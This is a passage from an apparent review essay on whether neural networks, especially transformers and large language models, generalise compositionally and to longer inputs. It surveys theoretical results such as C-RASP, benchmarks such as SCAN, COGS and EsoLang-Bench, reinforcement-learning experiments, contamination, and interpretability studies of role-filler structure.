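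A network may also fail to learn a function that it is able to compute. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on parity, and it failed on strings of only eight symbols. With 65,536 training examples, it got between 49.7% and 59.1% right on the training data itself, where guessing would give 50%. They think Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin have the best explanation. In parity, flipping any one symbol reverses the right answer. For functions this sensitive, weights that differ even slightly from the right ones do much worse, so small training steps are unlikely to reach the right ones.

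### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when training on short inputs is enough for a transformer to handle longer ones. They used C-RASP, a small programming language that imitates what transformers do easily. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare such counts. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The same program works for any number of brackets. Huang and colleagues' version can also use position in two limited ways, by looking a fixed distance back and by using repeating patterns such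 as "every second position".

"A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers" proves a guarantee for an idealised learner. The learner sees every input of length up to n/2 with the right answer, and it chooses a transformer that makes no mistakes on these inputs and is about as simple as possible. A simple transformer has, for example, few layers, small weights and little attention between distant positions based on position alone. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input of length up to n. This is because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training examples are that long.

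No C-RASP program exists for parity, for adding numbers of arbitrary length or for copying strings with repeated symbols. The proof for copying relies on a limit on how much information about the first half of a string can reach the second half. In transformers that the guarantee covers, this limit grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The information needed for a copy grows in proportion to the length, so it eventually exceeds the limit.

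To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer strings on exactly those 13. LSTMs had done well on all 17 in earlier work, so the architecture matters for the other four. Huang and colleagues chose the training settings using strings of up to 100 symbols, so poor settings are an unlikely cause of the failures. The theorem itself guarantees success where a program exists, but it doesn't rule out success elsewhere when test inputs are only twice as long as the training inputs.

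Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. For each task, they trained 135 transformers (three sizes, nine kinds of position encoding and five runs of each combination) on inputs of up to size 32. A task counted as solved if any one of these networks scored at least 90%, after correction for guessing, at every input size up to 256. Because this standard is generous, a failure is more informative than a success. C-RASP's predictions were correct for 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory's.

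Two of the three wrong predictions were about brackets nested to a limited depth, where C-RASP programs exist but no network generalised to longer strings. The third was on a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and returning what came after it. Some networks learned this task although C-RASP has no program for it. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to C-RASP's lack of content-dependent attention. However, they tested the plain version of the language, and Huang and colleagues' version, which can look at the previous symbol, does have programs for very similar tasks.

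The best position encoding differed from task to task, and none of the nine worked for all of them, so a transformer's failure on long inputs can come from one design choice that is easy to change. The theories don't explain why the best encoding depends on the task.

### How long the training examples need to be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee begins at some length, but their proof doesn't give that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no general method can calculate it, even for programs with two layers. They used the result that no algorithm can decide whether every system of equations such as x·y = z + 7 has a solution in whole numbers. For any such system, they can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the number of times each letter appears in it solves the equations.

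This program and one that accepts nothing agree on every string shorter than the first solution, so a learner trained only on shorter strings can't tell them apart. If someone could calculate a sufficient training length, they could check all strings up to that length and find out whether the equations have a solution, which is impossible in general. This limit applies to any learner, but it is a worst-case result and relies on numbers of growing precision. For transformers that use fixed-precision numbers, as real computers do, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

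In practice, a modest increase in length can help a great deal. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of training text between long strings and many strings. Their bound on the error at longer lengths has the form

error ≤ constant / (N · a(K)),

where N is the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. Let C be a length by which any difference between the learned function and the right one must show up. If the alphabet has two symbols, a(K) is the probability of getting at least C heads in K tosses of a fair coin. For C = 10, this is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, extra length helps little and more strings help more. Their experiments with small transformers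 followed the same pattern.

In an older experiment that Yang and colleagues recount, models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could handle 60, and giving them more examples made little difference. The training data therefore caused the first failure, even though no C-RASP program for addition exists.

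### Retrieval and copying in pretrained models

The networks in most of these tests were small and learned only one task. A large language model has many more layers and has trained on a vast amount of text, which might make the limits irrelevant. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examined this with ten tasks. In the six retrieval tasks, the model reads a string and then a query symbol, and must name the symbol just to the left or right of the query in the string. If the query occurs several times, the task specifies the first or the last occurrence. For example, in "k 7 m 7 p" with the query 7, the symbol to the right is m for the first 7 and p for the last. In the four copying tasks, the model copies a string forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols.

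C-RASP programs exist for six of the ten tasks, and a task's direction doesn't affect whether it has one. Finding a first occurrence is easier than finding a last one because these transformers can't attend to later positions. Each position can therefore have information about whether its symbol has occurred before, but not about whether it will occur again. Small transformers trained from scratch performed as the theory predicts.

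Veitsman and colleagues then gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using prompts with five worked examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, by training the already trained model further on the tasks. They used strings of up to 100 symbols for this training and tested the model on strings of 101 to 200.

| Task | C-RASP program | Pretrained models, 10–50 symbols | GPT-2 after fine-tuning, 101–200 symbols |
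|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve beside the only occurrence | yes | good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve beside the first occurrence | yes | poor | perfect |
| Retrieve beside the last occurrence | no | poor | errors |
| Copy without repeated symbols | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
| Copy with repeated symbols | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | errors |

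Pretraining had made the models good at copying repeated symbols, which should be hard under the theory, but left them poor at finding first occurrences, which should be easy. Those tests used short strings. When the models had to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of shuffled and repeated mock Latin, they made mistakes. The mistakes almost always began where the theory predicts, at a token that had been followed by different tokens earlier in the paragraph. Some excess of errors at such tokens is unsurprising, because they occur more than once by definition and so make up a larger share of the text than of its vocabulary. With the same prompts, the models had copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

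The advantage for going right or forwards came from pretraining. Transformers copy with the help of induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and fetch the symbol after it. Copying backwards needs heads that fetch the symbol before it. Veitsman and colleagues found that these backward heads were weaker than induction heads in pretrained models, and that fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened them. When they disabled the backward heads in a fine-tuned model, backward copying dropped to zero and forward copying was unaffected. Disabling the induction heads had the opposite effect.

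Fine-tuning removed both the difference between directions and the failures on first occurrences, which supports the training explanation. Ordinary text gives a model a lot of practice at continuing a phrase and very little at reciting one backwards. Direct practice was enough to make up for this, much as Irie and Lake would expect.

The four tasks that still failed support a moderate form of the architectural explanation. For any given length, there are transformer weights that copy repeated symbols correctly, but the architecture seems to make training prefer solutions that work only up to the practised length. The evidence comes from one model with absolute position encoding, and another encoding might change the result, as it did for the end-of-sequence problem. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit still matters for models trained on very long inputs. MLC's failures on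 longer outputs could have a similar cause, but nobody has tested those tasks this way.

### Swapping fragments

Length is only one way for a test to go beyond the training data. The coverage principle, which Willkomm and colleagues used to explain MLC's mistakes, is about new combinations of a fixed length. It comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their basic task has three input symbols and two hidden functions,

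t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

If the training inputs (a, b, p) and (c, d, p) have the same answer, a learner can guess that "a, b" and "c, d" are interchangeable. If it has also seen (a, b, q), it can answer (c, d, q) by swapping one pair for the other. A learner that relies on such swaps can answer the test inputs that a chain of swaps connects to the training data, but it has no basis for answering the rest.

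Chang and colleagues filled in the functions at random, so there was no other regularity to learn, and trained transformers from scratch. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough to make every ordinary test input reachable, but the networks needed more evidence than that. When trained on 10,000 examples, they learned inputs quickly if the interchangeable pairs had occurred together in many contexts and slowly if they had shared only one. On unreachable inputs, accuracy stayed at chance.

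The number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of symbols. Chang and colleagues proved that for two functions the exponent is 2.5 − 0.5/k, where k is the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it treats a swap as valid. They measured exponents of 2.26 for two functions and 2.58 for a chain of three. Doubling the number of symbols therefore requires a training set about 4.8 times as large for two functions and 6 times as large for three. The number of possible inputs grows by factors of 8 and 16, so the network needs a smaller share of them.

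A transformer with 20 times as many weights had the same exponents. On the task with two functions, Mamba, which keeps a running summary instead of using attention, had roughly the same exponents too. The coverage needed here seems to depend on the task and on learning by swaps, and changing the architecture made little difference.

A variation in which x₂ also feeds directly into the second function was much harder. Here, "a, b" and "c, d" are interchangeable only if b and d are the same symbol. The networks failed to form a single representation of the intermediate result. Even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, they needed 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96% accuracy on the rest.

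Because the functions were random, these experiments can't rule out that transformers sometimes do something cleverer. Real tasks often reuse the same operation at several steps, and a network with shared weights might exploit that. Pruthi and colleagues add that this kind of coverage concerns new inputs to a fixed chain of functions. Their own transformers had to handle new chains, which is a different and probably harder problem.

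### What writing out the steps changes

Chang and colleagues' networks needed far less data when they learned to write the intermediate result before the answer. The exponent for three functions fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the networks needed about the same amount of data for chains of two, three and five functions. Writing out each step turns one long chain into several short ones. The method didn't fully solve the variation where x₂ is used twice.

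An earlier study had made written steps look much less useful. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and on logic puzzles and an optimisation task. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when it had learned to write out its working. They concluded that such models match pieces of computation they have seen before, and thought that producing an answer one word at a time is a basic obstacle that step-by-step instructions can't remove. Chang and colleagues have since made the first idea precise. The second has not held up, because GPT-5 with reasoning switched on solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks at every size they tried, up to 128.

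Theory had already suggested that written steps should help. A transformer that may write as much as it likes can carry out any computation that a computer can. To track five objects, it can write down the arrangement after every move, so that each step depends only on the last arrangement and the next move. But this result, too, shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Kraus and colleagues proved that if the vocabulary is fixed and the position encoding is standard, any task whose steps a C-RASP program can write is still in TC⁰. So for tasks outside that class, such as tracking five objects, there is no guarantee that a model trained on short written solutions will manage longer ones.

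The model has trouble finding the right place in the input at each step and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The second difficulty is the last-occurrence problem, which GPT-2 failed to solve. Kraus and colleagues solve the first by giving each place in the input its own marker, called a signpost, which the model repeats in its working. To solve the second, they have the model record both the old and new values at each change. If a cell starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, its value must be 1. The model can work this out just by counting, which transformers extend well to longer inputs. The guarantee covers any computation if the model uses both methods and has enough signposts for the longest input.

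The transformers tested with these formats were trained on inputs of up to length 30. On parity, recording changes gave good accuracy up to length 60, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed. On tracking five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved on that. These results come from the best three runs for each format, so a typical run would probably do worse.

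The limit on tracking five objects applies to a single pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps, as in a chain of thought, adds passes without changing the architecture. If the model can already write such steps, it needs no further training either, and the prompt determines whether the limit applies. Kraus and colleagues found that pretrained models did better on longer inputs when the prompt showed them how to use signposts, although their weights stayed the same. The small transformers, by contrast, had learned the format in training. Signposts also depend partly on the model's design, because the vocabulary must contain enough of them for the longest input the model will receive.

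## What do large language models show?

Most large language models use the same transformer design that fails on new combinations after conventional training, but they are trained very differently. Text from the web contains far more words and combinations of words than any benchmark. Irie and Lake point out that predicting the next word also gives a model some practice at learning from context. If training is the main cause of the failures, these models should do much better than small transformers trained only on SCAN or COGS. They generally do, but size alone did not produce this improvement, and even strong models have done badly when the parts being combined were unfamiliar.

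### Larger models on the old benchmarks

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared pretrained models with 60 million to 540 billion weights on tests that included COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. They adapted the models to each task in three ways. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, prompt tuning kept the weights fixed and trained a small number of added values, and in-context learning put solved examples in the prompt without any training.

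With fine-tuning, accuracy on new combinations stayed flat or fell as the models grew, except on the CFQ benchmark. With in-context learning, accuracy rose steadily, but the largest model still generally did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones. Prompt tuning benefited more from size than fine-tuning did.

One of their tests shows how a larger model could do worse. Most of the training requests were about either a calendar or a company's structure, and only 8 to 32 combined the two. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 model looked up the user's team and invited its members, but the T5 model with 11 billion weights created an event called "Team Meeting" and invited nobody from the team. Larger fine-tuned models made this kind of error more often, perhaps because they can fit a small training set without learning to combine the two kinds of request.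 Qiu and colleagues saw no such trend with prompt tuning or in-context learning, which do not change the model's own weights.

### Step-by-step prompts

The best-known early success came from changing the prompt. In least-to-most prompting, the examples show the model how to break a problem into smaller ones. The model solves the smallest first, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. For "jump around right thrice", the model would work out "jump right", then "jump around right", and then the whole command. On SCAN's length split, a version of GPT-3 got 16.7% right with a standard prompt and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. With chain-of-thought examples, which show the reasoning steps but don't first break up the command, it got about 16%. An extension of least-to-most prompting to CFQ beat the best earlier results with about 1% of the usual training examples.

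The weights were the same throughout, so the 16.7% badly underestimated what the model could do. But the researchers worked out how to divide a SCAN command and put this into the prompt, so they supplied part of the solution, much as the designers of some specialised architectures did. Russin and colleagues consider the objection that an ability so dependent on the prompt can't be genuine, and reply that people's performance also depends heavily on their instructions. It does, but most people would understand without a demonstration that "thrice" applies to what comes before it.

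Better prompts did not fix every failure at the time. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented languages even with a prompt that sorted the study examples from short to long. Nobody seems to have published a later model's score on the same languages.

Later models do better on SCAN without special prompts. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that when models saw examples and answered directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93.1% of the commands right, DeepSeek-V3 91.9% and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights 24.9%. Chain of thought lowered the scores of ten of the twelve models, including the best two. So writing out steps helps when they match the structure of the problem, and can hurt when they don't. The study tested prompting rather than withheld combinations, so its figures aren't comparable with those for "add jump" or the length split.

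### Invented words and rare programming languages

A harder test gives a model familiar problems in an unfamiliar form. *DecompSR* (2025) contains short stories about where things are relative to each other, and the model has to combine k relations to answer a question. One experiment replaced the English words with invented ones. The prompt included five worked examples, each with the story in both English and the invented words, but no word-by-word translation. For k=1, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37%, while the accuracy of o4-mini, which is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 99% to 51%. From k=2 on, performance was no better than guessing.

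This is weaker evidence of a failure to combine parts than it looks, because the models had mostly failed to learn the words. A model that gets one relation right half the time would get two in a row right only about a quarter of the time, even if it combined them perfectly.

Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison, since the model can have the full documentation. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in ordinary and very rare languages. One of the rare languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and including three solved examples in the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 points. The models knew the algorithms but could rarely express them in commands they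 had just read about. However, a skilled programmer would also find Brainfuck much harder than Python, and the comparison includes no human scores.

The models did much better when they had tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let them edit files, run programs and submit each answer up to three times. GPT-5.4 then solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. The table gives its Brainfuck results from both studies.

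| What GPT-5.4 had | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Tools, but only programs written directly in Brainfuck | 29 |
| Tools, with no restriction | 79 |

The last gain came when the model began writing Python programs that print Brainfuck programs, which nobody had suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. On one problem, the 1,884-byte Brainfuck program it wrote directly failed, so it wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. In Python the model can name memory cells and reuse code, but when it writes Brainfuck directly it has to keep track of every position itself.

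Written advice to use generators did not help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. The model solved 64 when given a small library of Python code for building generators. The library contained no solved problems.

An agent that works this way turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as the two-stream network did with "jump twice". That may be all that matters to an engineer, but the agent's performance is harder to interpret as evidence about the network, because the computer that runs the Python code does part of the combining. Both studies also used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may need less help.

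### Training on parts or on combinations

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers and leaves it to find the steps. Several recent experiments tested whether this training teaches a model to combine skills. Most used small models because the researchers had to control the training.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 in [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete position 0, leaving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of a model with four billion weights on single steps and another on combined tasks, for the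 same number of training steps. Training used sizes from 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30.

The copy of the model trained on single steps improved at those steps but hardly at all at combining insertions and deletions. The copy trained on combined tasks improved at both. The difference was largest on tasks that required working out several branches and merging the results. On larger problems of this kind, the copy trained on single steps had accuracy near zero, although every copy was almost perfect on the individual steps.

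He and colleagues give two reasons. First, small errors compound, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps 60% of the time and thirty steps only 21% of the time. Second, in a combined task the model has to work on its own intermediate results, which may look unlike anything in the single-step training. This is a coverage problem of the kind that affected smaller networks. Each combined task contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice per example, which may weaken the comparison. But the first copy had already learned the operations, so extra practice at them can't explain much.

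Other experiments also suggest that training needs to include some combinations, and that a few simple ones can help a lot. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. A model with four billion weights got 40.3% of chains of three problems right after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 69.4% after training on the joined pairs. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.4%. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained only on chains of three functions could also carry out the functions one at a time. On unseen chains of two to eight functions, reinforcement learning beat training on worked solutions by about 40 points on average, but the gap was much smaller on chains the models had already seen.

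On *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning helped models with harder problems of a familiar type but helped them little with problems that combined several learned strategies.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has never seen combined. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning creates new skills by composing old ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, it extended chains of skills from two parts to between three and five only if earlier training had included two-part examples. Without them the model did not improve, even though it had each skill separately. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers a model sometimes gets right, so it cannot help a model that never solves a three-part problem.

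### Learning in context and learning in the weights

In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin and colleagues offer an explanation for why large models generalise better than small ones trained on a single task. They distinguish in-weight learning, which slowly adjusts a network's weights during training, from in-context learning, in which the same network learns while its weights stay fixed. The two can have different inductive biases, so in-weight learning that is not systematic could still produce a network whose in-context learning is systematic.

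MLC deliberately trains networks to learn from examples in the prompt. Russin and colleagues argue that pretraining has a similar effect, although nobody designs the text for it. In both cases, a combination may be new relative to the examples in the prompt, but the network has already been trained to learn from such examples. *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to people and adds that architecture may still matter, since it affects whether in-context learning develops at all.

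*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reports the most direct test. The experiment combines five colours with five animals and gives each of the 25 pairs a place on a grid. The colour determines the horizontal position and the animal the vertical one, or the other way round. The learner sees where nine of the pairs go, one full row and one full column, and has to place the other 16.

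A network trained from scratch on the nine pairs learned them but failed on the rest. After meta-learning on similar tasks, a network did well on the new pairs without any change to its weights. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two language models from 2022 and 2023, also did well when given the nine pairs in a prompt, although nobody had trained them for the task.

All of them did badly from the prompt alone when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that the colour and the animal each affected both coordinates. They explain this by saying that the rotated version has no simple rule, but it has one. Each position is still the sum of a part that depends on the colour and a part that depends on the animal. Suppose that the rotated position is (x − y, x + y), where x is 3 for blue and 1 for red, and y is 2 for alligators and 4 for elephants. The learner can find the blue alligator from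 three pairs it has seen:

blue elephant + red alligator − red elephant = (−1, 7) + (−1, 3) − (−3, 5) = (1, 5).

Two partners per value are enough for additive image features for the same reason. So the nine pairs determine all the others in both versions, but the models succeeded only on the version where each word fixes one coordinate. Their in-context learning, like MLC's, seems to favour certain familiar kinds of rule.

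*Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) provides better evidence for the proposal. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch in a way that rewarded in-context learning. It generalised to new combinations significantly better than the same kind of model without this training, and more in-context problems during training led to better results. The model had no pretraining, so the test examples can't have been in earlier training data.

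In-weight learning can be systematic. Nine examples are very few for a network that starts from random weights. When trained on a wide enough vocabulary, Patel and colleagues' transformers learned in their weights to use "jump" in new commands, and Redhardt and colleagues' plain networks learned to combine modules. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, and it improved performance on chains that were not in the training data.

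Learning something in context does not guarantee that a model can combine it with what it already knows. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn an arrangement of words, such as a line, from the prompt and then use it in another task. Open-weight models did poorly, even with successful examples in the prompt. The strongest reasoning models did much better, especially with lines, but still made errors. The paper concludes that the errors did not come from a failure to learn the rule.

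### Has the model seen the test before?

A high score on supposedly new combinations is weak evidence of systematic generalisation if those combinations were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for large models because their developers rarely publish the training data and popular benchmarks are widely available online. A model may also have seen a near copy of a test, or the same combination in another setting.

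Contamination can't easily explain the 99.7% on SCAN. The benchmark had been public for years, but a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher than 16.7% with an ordinary prompt. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for some results on linguistics puzzles, in which people work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 19 puzzles perfectly. Most were about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, which the model could translate without using the puzzle. But at least 15 of the 19 were from the easier levels, so the model's knowledge of the languages may not fully explain its success.

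Rewriting a known test gives a rough idea of how much memorisation inflates scores. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 study in which some models scored up to 8% lower on newly written school mathematics problems than on a well-known set of the same kind. In another 2024 study, changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' scores by up to 13%. Drops of this size suggest that memorisation inflated the scores, but that most of the ability was real.

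Pretraining can make even careful experiments hard to interpret. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), researchers used Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. They removed every expression of the form A/B+C from the reinforcement learning data, along with longer expressions built on it, and the model still recovered them. This shows that the training could bring back a withheld pattern, but the pattern may not have been new to the model, which had probably seen many examples of such arithmetic in pretraining.

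Training a model from scratch avoids the problem of not knowing what data it has seen. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer pretrained on chains of rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether the final answer was right, then enabled it to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model had rarely solved, even with many more attempts. The model is tiny compared with a commercial one, so the results may not carry over. *COGITAO* (2025) introduces a collection of visual puzzles for testing new combinations. It includes scores for commercial models, but only as a reference point, because nobody outside the companies knows the training data.

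### What a high score can refute

Even without contamination, we can't tell what caused a large language model's success. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks failed SCAN's length split in 2018 and GPT-3 succeeded four years later, but the architecture, the number of weights, the training data and the form of the test had all changed. GPT-3 scored low with the ordinary prompt, so it needed the new one. Nobody knows whether an LSTM with the same amount of training could have used the new prompt too.

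The successes refute the strong claims that a transformer needs built-in symbolic parts, or practice episodes designed by a researcher as in MLC, to produce new combinations correctly. Griffiths and colleagues describe a model writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, which is unlikely to have been in its training data. They also cite a study in which about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. This is better evidence because the researchers checked the sentences against the training set.

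Failures need the same caution. A model's score of 2 out of 80 on Brainfuck looked like a basic inability to use a new language, but the same model scored 79 out of 80 once it could run programs. A low score from one prompt doesn't establish a limit of the architecture, just as low COGS scores obtained with early stopping didn't.

None of this meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a guarantee. Griffiths and colleagues note that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can still make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request it would otherwise handle safely. They also note that people learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large models routinely train on trillions of tokens. Language models trained on a human amount of text are much less impressive, so another architecture might still learn to generalise from far less.

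## Can a network represent parts and wholes and still fail to generalise?

A network's accuracy on new combinations reveals little about how it stores a sentence or a command, so some researchers have examined the vectors and weights of trained networks. They find that ordinary training often produces representations made of separate parts, close to the ones Smolensky worked out by hand in 1990. Networks of the same kinds still fail on new combinations, so such representations can't be enough for a network to generalise.

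### Rebuilding a network's vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper with Smolensky among its authors, tested whether they could replace a network's vectors with a formula that binds fillers to roles. Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The encoder compresses the list into a single vector E, and the decoder writes the answer from E alone. They train a second, much simpler model to imitate E with

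E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a vector for a letter, rᵢ is a vector for its role, and W and b reshape and shift the sum. The researchers decide in advance what the roles are, and training finds the vectors. They then feed the imitation to the original decoder and count how often the whole answer is still right.

A trained network need not fit such a formula. If a letter's role is its place from the left, for example, the formula implies that

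E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z).

These roles worked badly for the reversing network. But when each role combined the letter's place from the left with its place from the right, the imitation was at least 99.98% accurate for all ten copies of the network. The same roles averaged at least 97% accuracy for each of four network designs on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. A scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than this 21-role scheme, so more adjustable numbers alone don't explain the success.

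McCoy and colleagues also analysed GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model, on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's vectors for the problem in every layer and let it write the answer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the original model's.

### Does the network use this structure?

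The formula can reconstruct a network's vectors well even if the network itself doesn't combine roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building an encoder that gives every pairing of letter and place an unrelated random vector, so "A in first place" has nothing in common with "A in second place". The formula still reconstructed the encoder's vectors well, because it can have enough freedom to store each pairing separately.

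They therefore withheld some pairings, such as C in third place, when fitting the formula, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the network has no general way of binding letters to places, the best the formula can do with n unfamiliar pairings is to put the leftover letters into the empty places at random. That is right once in n! attempts, or one in six for three pairings. The reconstruction failed completely for the encoder with random vectors, but it did much better than this baseline for almost all the trained networks. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a transformer that interleaved lists. The results also depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In three language models, accuracy on withheld pairings was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty didn't help with the random vectors, so it can't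 create a regularity that the vectors lack.

Even a systematic reconstruction might describe a pattern that the network does not use, so McCoy and colleagues test this by editing the vectors. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, they subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and add its vector for "U in third place". If the network relies on this structure, it should answer as though it had been given the new list. In GPT-OSS, 31 kinds of edit succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in "−2 + 3 * −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject.

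An edit that moves an adjective might change only its place in the word order, not its grammatical position, so the researchers compared pairs of edits that both move a word between the same two places, for example from fifth to eighth, but between different grammatical positions. In sentences with prepositional phrases, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. In sentences with relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical position, but apparently mixes it with word order.

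The edits are good evidence that the structure affects the model's answers on these tasks, but they don't show that it would do so on unfamiliar kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified the vectors that control attention. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original was almost perfect. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. So a reconstruction that fits familiar data can underestimate or overestimate how well a network will generalise.

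### The hedgehog

McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings of letters and positions only from their formula. The networks had trained on lists with the letters in many different positions, so the experiments show how a network represents familiar pairings. COGS is a harder test because its training data includes "hedgehog" as a subject but never as an object. Kim and Linzen's networks often failed on sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", which should have been easy if networks bind words to roles systematically.

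McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form systematic representations only for the pairings it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector. Its vectors were reported to follow patterns such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

But word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, word2vec would not have learned the right vector for it, although the other words would still follow the pattern. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but haven't tested it on the networks that failed.

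An experiment in Kim and Linzen's appendix suggests that the explanation is too strict. They increased the number of training examples for each test word from one to 100, but never showed the word in the role they tested. The table gives the percentage of sentences each network got right when a common noun became an object.

| How the noun appeared in training | Transformer | One-directional LSTM | Two-directional LSTM |
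|---|---|---|---|
| As a subject, 1 example | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| As a subject, 100 examples | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| By itself, 1 example | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| By itself, 100 examples | 82 | 1 | 5 |

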